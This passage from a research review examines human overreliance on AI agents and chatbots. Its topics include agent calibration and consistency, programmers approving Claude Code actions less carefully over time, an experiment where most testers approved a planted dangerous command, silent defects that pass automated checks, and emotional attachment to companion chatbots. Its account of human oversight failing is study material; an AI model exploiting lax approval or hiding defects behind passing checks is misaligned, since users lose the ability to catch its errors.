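The calibration of agents' stated confidence has improved noticeably. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination, meaning whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it solves than about those it fails, generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the open-ended ones, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

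A user deciding what to check needs discrimination more than calibration. Suppose an agent solves 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80% confidence in every result. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her find the 20 wrong results. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* comes close to this. It solved 80% of the tasks, but its discrimination score was only 0.54, which is roughly the probability that it was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Chance would give 0.5.

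The tracker's results are somewhat more encouraging on whether agents succeed on the same tasks each time. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on this kind of consistency, while the other 11 scored between 0.55 and 0.80. Part of this gap comes from the formula, (2*p* − 1)², under which an agent that solves 80% of tasks on average can't score below 0.36, while one that solves half of them can score zero. Agents can also score high by repeatedly failing the same tasks, which is mostly why the least accurate agent scored 0.80 despite solving only 17% of the tasks.

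Agents may reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. This could make agents harder to supervise. An operator who knows how a pump normally behaves can notice when it does something odd, but a user who sees an agent follow a different sequence every time has less idea of what is normal.

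These results are limited because each set of tasks used only one software framework for running the agents, the customer-service set contained just 26 tasks, and companies have since released stronger models. The results still show that an agent can become much more accurate without its failures becoming much easier to predict, so users who learn only that a new model is better may not know where they still need to check its work.

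Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be useful if a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it works alone. Their argument depends on the reviewer catching the failures.

### Do programmers keep checking a coding agent?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on "auto-approve" to let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. But over the same range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, with the rate rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

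Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving every action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer monitoring. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. In Anthropic's classification, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many errors users missed.

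The data also don't show that success caused the increase in auto-approval. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more satisfied group. Some users may also have wanted auto-approve from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

Anthropic later tested more directly whether users check an agent's requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a specially built environment. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

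This closely resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that busy operators were more likely to miss a late failure. But Anthropic published its result to promote an automatic system that replaces most of these human approvals, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. They may also have become less willing to object without becoming worse at recognising danger.

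In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they were evidently still exercising judgement. Plans come up less often and involve choices the user may disagree with, so reading one is more likely to be worth the effort than reading another routine command.

One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking a system's work at first, then no longer thinking about it once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Together with Anthropic's data, this makes it fairly likely that people check AI agents less after repeated success, as they do with older automation. Beliefs about a machine's mind could also contribute, since people give Claude Code instructions in ordinary language. None of these studies measured whether users came to see Claude Code as a capable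 colleague.

### When checking doesn't find the error

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks using a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made the program fail the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The program with the silent defect passed the checks but violated one of the written requirements. The experimenters had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee a program was correct.

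Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence barely indicated whether the program worked. In the first round, it averaged 4.12 when they didn't fix the defect and 4.30 when they did.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example of their own or asking the agent to look for mistakes. Often these extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again didn't expose the mistake, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35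 cases participants produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

This limits how far measures of vigilance carry over from older automation. Someone who looks at a gauge at the right moment can see the pointer drift, so an eye tracker gives a good idea of how well she is monitoring it. But a programmer can look straight at faulty code and see nothing wrong. Neither gaze nor the amount of typing or mouse movement reliably indicated whether participants would fix a defect. Time spent on a task was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though fixing a defect also takes time.

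The checking formula includes *q*, the chance that a check will reveal an error. People made an extra check in 65 cases and fixed the defect in 28 (43%). Their high confidence suggests they thought their checks worked much better than that. A user who overestimates *q* can judge an agent's error rate correctly, check its work and still rely on it too much.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that people will learn to supervise agents just by using them, particularly if they never find out about the defects they miss.

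Participants saw the results of their first three programs before starting the second round. In that round they made extra checks about as often as before, in 91% of cases compared with 92%, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants recognised it more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice, as well as the feedback, may have contributed to the improvement in finding the defect.

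### Does a steady chatbot make people check less?

In the 1993 experiment, people caught far more failures when a computer's accuracy alternated than when it stayed the same. The studies of chatbots and agents discussed here show that people check less as they gain experience or as a session goes on, but none includes a comparison group whose system performed less steadily. Fatigue, habit or a justified belief that the system is good could therefore also explain the drop in checking.

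Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, because they could see whether a visible failure made people more alert to the next silent defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The researchers cautiously suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that one success may be enough to undo the effect.

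If the effect of a failure had merely worn off, participants' success rate should have returned to around 39%, their rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Instead it dropped to 9%. But that figure comes from only 11 cases involving six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so it may have little to do with the order of events. The 39% isn't a clean baseline either, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

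A chatbot's accuracy varies widely from one topic to another, but this variation may not keep people alert. In the flight simulator, the operators could see the gauges drifting more often in bad periods. A chatbot user can respond to a bad period only if she notices that the answers have become worse. If the errors are as fluent as the correct answers, a chatbot that alternates between good and bad periods will look steady to her, and she may check it no more than one that really is steady.

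An experiment could test this by giving people other work to do while they use a chatbot whose accuracy is either constant or alternating. The errors would be easy to recognise for half of each group and silent for the other half. If alternating accuracy increased checking only when the errors were easy to recognise, then variation would keep people vigilant only if they could see it.

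## Is emotional reliance on a chatbot different?

Questions about gauge faults, population figures and visa rules have right answers, so they may be a poor test of why people rely on a chatbot for companionship. People who thought ChatGPT could feel took less of its advice on population questions, where feelings do seem irrelevant. But suppose the chatbot was wrong about the visa, and the traveller, stuck at an airport overnight, writes to it about how stupid she feels. Although she could have checked the visa rule on the embassy's website, she has nothing to check the chatbot's sympathy against, and she may care a good deal about whether the chatbot really feels it.

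Emotional reliance means turning to a system for comfort, reassurance or company. Because it is a behaviour, the most direct measures are how often people turn to the chatbot, how long they use it and how much they tell it. Researchers more often use questionnaires. Some ask about emotional dependence, roughly how much a person needs the chatbot to feel all right. Others ask about problematic use, meaning use that the person struggles to control or that crowds out other things.

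Overreliance is harder to identify with emotional support than with factual advice, where accepting a wrong answer is enough to show it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be growing lonelier because of it, or it may be helping her through a bad year. To find out which, researchers have to look at the rest of her life, including how lonely she feels and how much she sees other people.

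### Who becomes dependent?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

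The conditions had no statistically significant effect. The conversations did differ between conditions, so a failure to change them can't explain the result. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 327 people used each mode, enough to detect a difference of a little over 0.2 standard deviations between two modes. An engaging voice therefore probably doesn't make people much more dependent within a month, though a smaller effect could still matter over years.

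People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted it more and were more socially attracted to it, roughly meaning they liked it as a potential friend, reported more dependence and more problematic use. These differences were not assigned, so cause and effect could go in either direction. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot heavily. Trust and social attraction are also not the same as believing that the chatbot has a mind.

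Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell what would have happened without one. Guingrich and Graziano made that comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who more strongly desired social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and Guingrich and Graziano argue that this perception is part of how a chatbot affects someone's social life. However, these results may not apply to people who talk to a companion for hours rather than ten minutes a day.

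Attachment can grow when people use a chatbot for emotional support. In a five-week exploratory study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, researchers encouraged 89 people to use a commercial chatbot this way while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The study reports significant increases in attachment. Together with the MIT and OpenAI trial, this suggests that why people use a chatbot may matter more than how it sounds.

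Loneliness could also explain why frequent users of companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment. According to Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, people who lack social contact see human-like minds more readily, so the same need could lead someone both to download a companion and to believe it has feelings. Using the app might also create the belief, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

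Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, offer some hypotheses about which users are most likely to see a mind in a chatbot. They had language models play both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations, gave each simulated user a trait, and measured the share of its messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. Attachment anxiety, roughly a fear that other people will leave or won't care, raised that share by 13 percentage points on average, and an unmet need for company raised it by 10. Whether the assistant had instructions to flatter the user or to encourage the user's independence made no difference.

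These results are no substitute for evidence about people. The effect of attachment anxiety ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user. Describing the user as new to AI raised the share, but so did describing her as very experienced. The measure also counted questions like "What do you think?", which people may type without meaning much. The hypothesis is still worth testing on real users. If it is right, making chatbots less warm would do little to help the people most inclined to see a mind in them.

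### Can a machine comfort people because it doesn't feel?

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, argue that something that cannot feel can sometimes comfort people better than something that can. They first asked 199 people to rate humans and AI systems in general on a seven-point scale. People rated the capacity for empathy at 6.4 for humans and 2.7 for AI, and the capacity to judge others negatively at 6.2 for humans and 3.8 for AI. Someone who confides in a machine might therefore worry less about being judged, and might also be pleasantly surprised by a kind reply.

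In the first experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a university bookstore and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude about it. They wrote about the encounter to what they were told was either a coworker or an AI system, and then everyone heard the same recorded message of support. People who thought the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. The supposed AI again did better than either human, though its advantage on anxiety was about half as large.

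Since everyone heard the same message, only their beliefs about its source could have made the difference. This is much better evidence that beliefs matter than the correlations for factual advice. It is less certain that these were beliefs about a mind, because a coworker can also repeat what they are told. Gossip is a less likely explanation for the result with the hotline worker, but people may still have felt awkward about taking up a stranger's time. Raveendhran and Foulk also acknowledge that they can't tell whether people thought the AI was unable to judge them or had no motive to.

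In the third experiment, which used real exchanges, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and got one reply, from either a chatbot or another participant. Those who wrote to the chatbot were again less afraid of being judged, but no less anxious, stressed or upset. Raveendhran and Foulk point to an indirect effect, in which the chatbot reduced fear of judgement and people with less of that fear felt better. If reducing that fear did improve people's mood, something else about the chatbot must have worsened it by a similar amount. But the link between fear and mood may not have been causal, since anxious people are likely to worry about being judged anyway.

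In a fourth experiment, 499 people talked to the same chatbot, but some believed they were talking to a hotline worker. Afterwards they rated its empathy on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". The average was 72 among people who knew it was an AI and 65 among those who thought it was human. But people had expected far less empathy from an AI, so those who knew it was one could have given it a higher rating while still finding it less empathetic than the other group did.

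In a similar experiment with 294 people, those who knew they were talking to an AI agreed more strongly that they could count on this form of support in future, by about a third of a standard deviation. This rating is close to a measure of emotional reliance. The difference was no longer significant in the last experiment, where the human helpers were real people. All the experiments concerned minor upsets and used ratings made straight afterwards, so none shows that people would return to the chatbot later.

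Other experiments have found that a human label helps. Raveendhran and Foulk describe earlier work in which people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI, even though the reply was identical. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans did only when it was labelled as human. These findings are compatible, because being safe from judgement is different from being understood. The traveller might find it easier to admit her mistake to a machine and also feel lonelier afterwards.

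Evidence on whether people open up more to a supposed human is mixed. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had people talk to two chatbots, one of which was introduced as human. People disclosed more to that one, found it more comforting, and rated it higher on agency and experience. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that the study had only 22 participants, that the two chatbots followed the same script under the names "Sam" and "Chatbot D12", and that most participants suspected both were chatbots.

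So the introduction may have changed how people behaved without changing what they believed. Someone who doubts that Sam exists may still write Sam a fuller answer, out of politeness or because the experimenter seems to want one. But in a larger experiment, *Digital confessions*, 286 participants reported equally intimate disclosures to a human and to a chatbot. They feared judgement less from the chatbot, as in Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, but trusted the human more. Only their sense of anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were. A company could change that without making its chatbot seem any more or less alive.

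### What do people miss when a companion changes?

Steady accuracy matters little to someone who wants company. She is more likely to want the chatbot's character to stay constant, with the same tone, memories and attitude towards her as it had yesterday. This is different from always giving the same answer. A companion that responded to "I had a bad day" in identical words each evening would soon stop comforting her.

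When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, users found out how much their companion's consistent behaviour mattered to them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) notes that roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. It proposes that the change could cause "identity discontinuity", in which users feel that their companion is no longer the same individual, and that this could lead them to mourn.

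*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises research that compared Reddit posts about this change with posts about OpenAI's later switch to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that the companion they knew was completely gone. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for how it used to be.

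The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing their companion than a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn it more than any of these. The only loss on the list they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet. People often misjudge how they will react to a loss, but the gap between disappointment and mourning suggests that users saw the companion as more than a good product.

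The protests over GPT-4o had more varied causes. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily brought it back for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that it would also withdraw GPT-4o from developers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold," "robotic" and "soulless." In a sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Of those, 93 also expressed practical dependence on the model. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around them, and they missed being able to depend on it.

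Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) show the same range. One person wrote that the removal felt "like losing a companion", while another complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Anger at OpenAI was also a large part of the reaction. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and found that 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People who post in a campaign are probably more attached or more annoyed than most users, so these shares describe the campaign, not ChatGPT users in general.

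It is hard to tell from such posts whether people mourned a mind or behaviour they had come to rely on. "Soulless" could mean that nobody is there, or just that the writing is bland. In Replika's case, belief in a mind was closely connected to behaviour. Users still had the app, but they concluded from its changed behaviour that their companion was gone. For someone who believes a companion has a mind, consistent behaviour may be the main evidence that the same mind is still present.

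Losing a chatbot's familiar manner could also be enough by itself to cause grief. People are sad when a favourite café closes, even though they don't think it had feelings. The comparison with cars counts slightly against this explanation, because users expected to mourn a car less, although it can also be familiar and dependable. But a car doesn't remember what its owner said last week. The comparison with pets is also inconclusive, because a dog has feelings and also greets its owner the same way every evening.

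To separate the effects of behaviour and belief, researchers would have to vary what users are told independently of how the chatbot behaves. Some users would be told that a new model now runs their companion, although its manner stays the same. Others would be told nothing, but their companion would become brisk and formal. If users are attached to the companion's manner, only the second group should be upset. If they think of each model as a distinct mind, the first group should be upset even though the replies sound familiar. Real updates can't provide this evidence because the announcement and the change in manner usually come together.

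### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

Some legislators have assumed that users' beliefs matter enough to justify regulation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must state clearly that it isn't one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell her that she is talking to an AI and, during continuing use, remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. The law doesn't require reminders for an adult who knows that her companion is software, but New York's law on AI companions, as enacted in 2025, does.

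California has since added rules that don't depend on what users believe. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that in September 2026 the governor signed a law limiting the time minors can spend with chatbots and requiring operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The case for telling people whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot is straightforward when they would otherwise be wrong. People can't always tell, and many participants in Jones and colleagues' last experiment mistook a human for an AI. A notice takes little effort to provide, and people deciding whether to confide in a stranger are entitled to know whether it is a person. Repeated reminders need a further argument, because the user already has the information. Supporters could point out that people who felt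 more socially attracted to the chatbot in the MIT and OpenAI trial were more dependent on it. If a reminder weakened that attraction, it might also reduce dependence.

But people can know that a chatbot isn't human and still believe that it has a mind, as many do about dogs. Colombatto's participants knew that ChatGPT was an AI, and many still thought it might be conscious. Even Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work didn't measurably lower ratings of the models' mental capacities, so a single sentence on the screen seems unlikely to do so.

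UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that reminders could also do harm. They expect little benefit for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to, and they warn that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. The traveller at the airport, for example, has no one else awake to talk to, so a notice that she is not talking to a person might only make her feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies choose the wording and timing carefully.

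Raveendhran and Foulk's results suggest another way reminders could backfire. If people find it comforting to confide in something that won't judge them, reminding them that it is a machine could make confiding in it more comforting, and they might use it more. This would be good for someone who needs to talk about a bad day, but it is the opposite of what a law against dependence is meant to achieve.

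Both objections are still predictions. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. The experiments on labels are only indirect evidence, because they compared people who were told different things about a chatbot before they started using it. Someone with a companion chatbot sees the reminder during an ongoing relationship, and may have months of conversations to weigh against it.

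California's reminder also combines advice to take a break with a statement that the chatbot isn't human, and the two could have different effects. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about 11 messages a day, so a notice after three hours of continuing use would reach only unusually heavy users. It makes sense to reach them, because heavier use was associated with worse outcomes in that trial. The advice to take a break may be more useful to them than the statement, since it concerns how long they spend rather than what they believe. But even that advice may become less effective with repetition, as permission requests seemed to in Anthropic's test of its coding agent.
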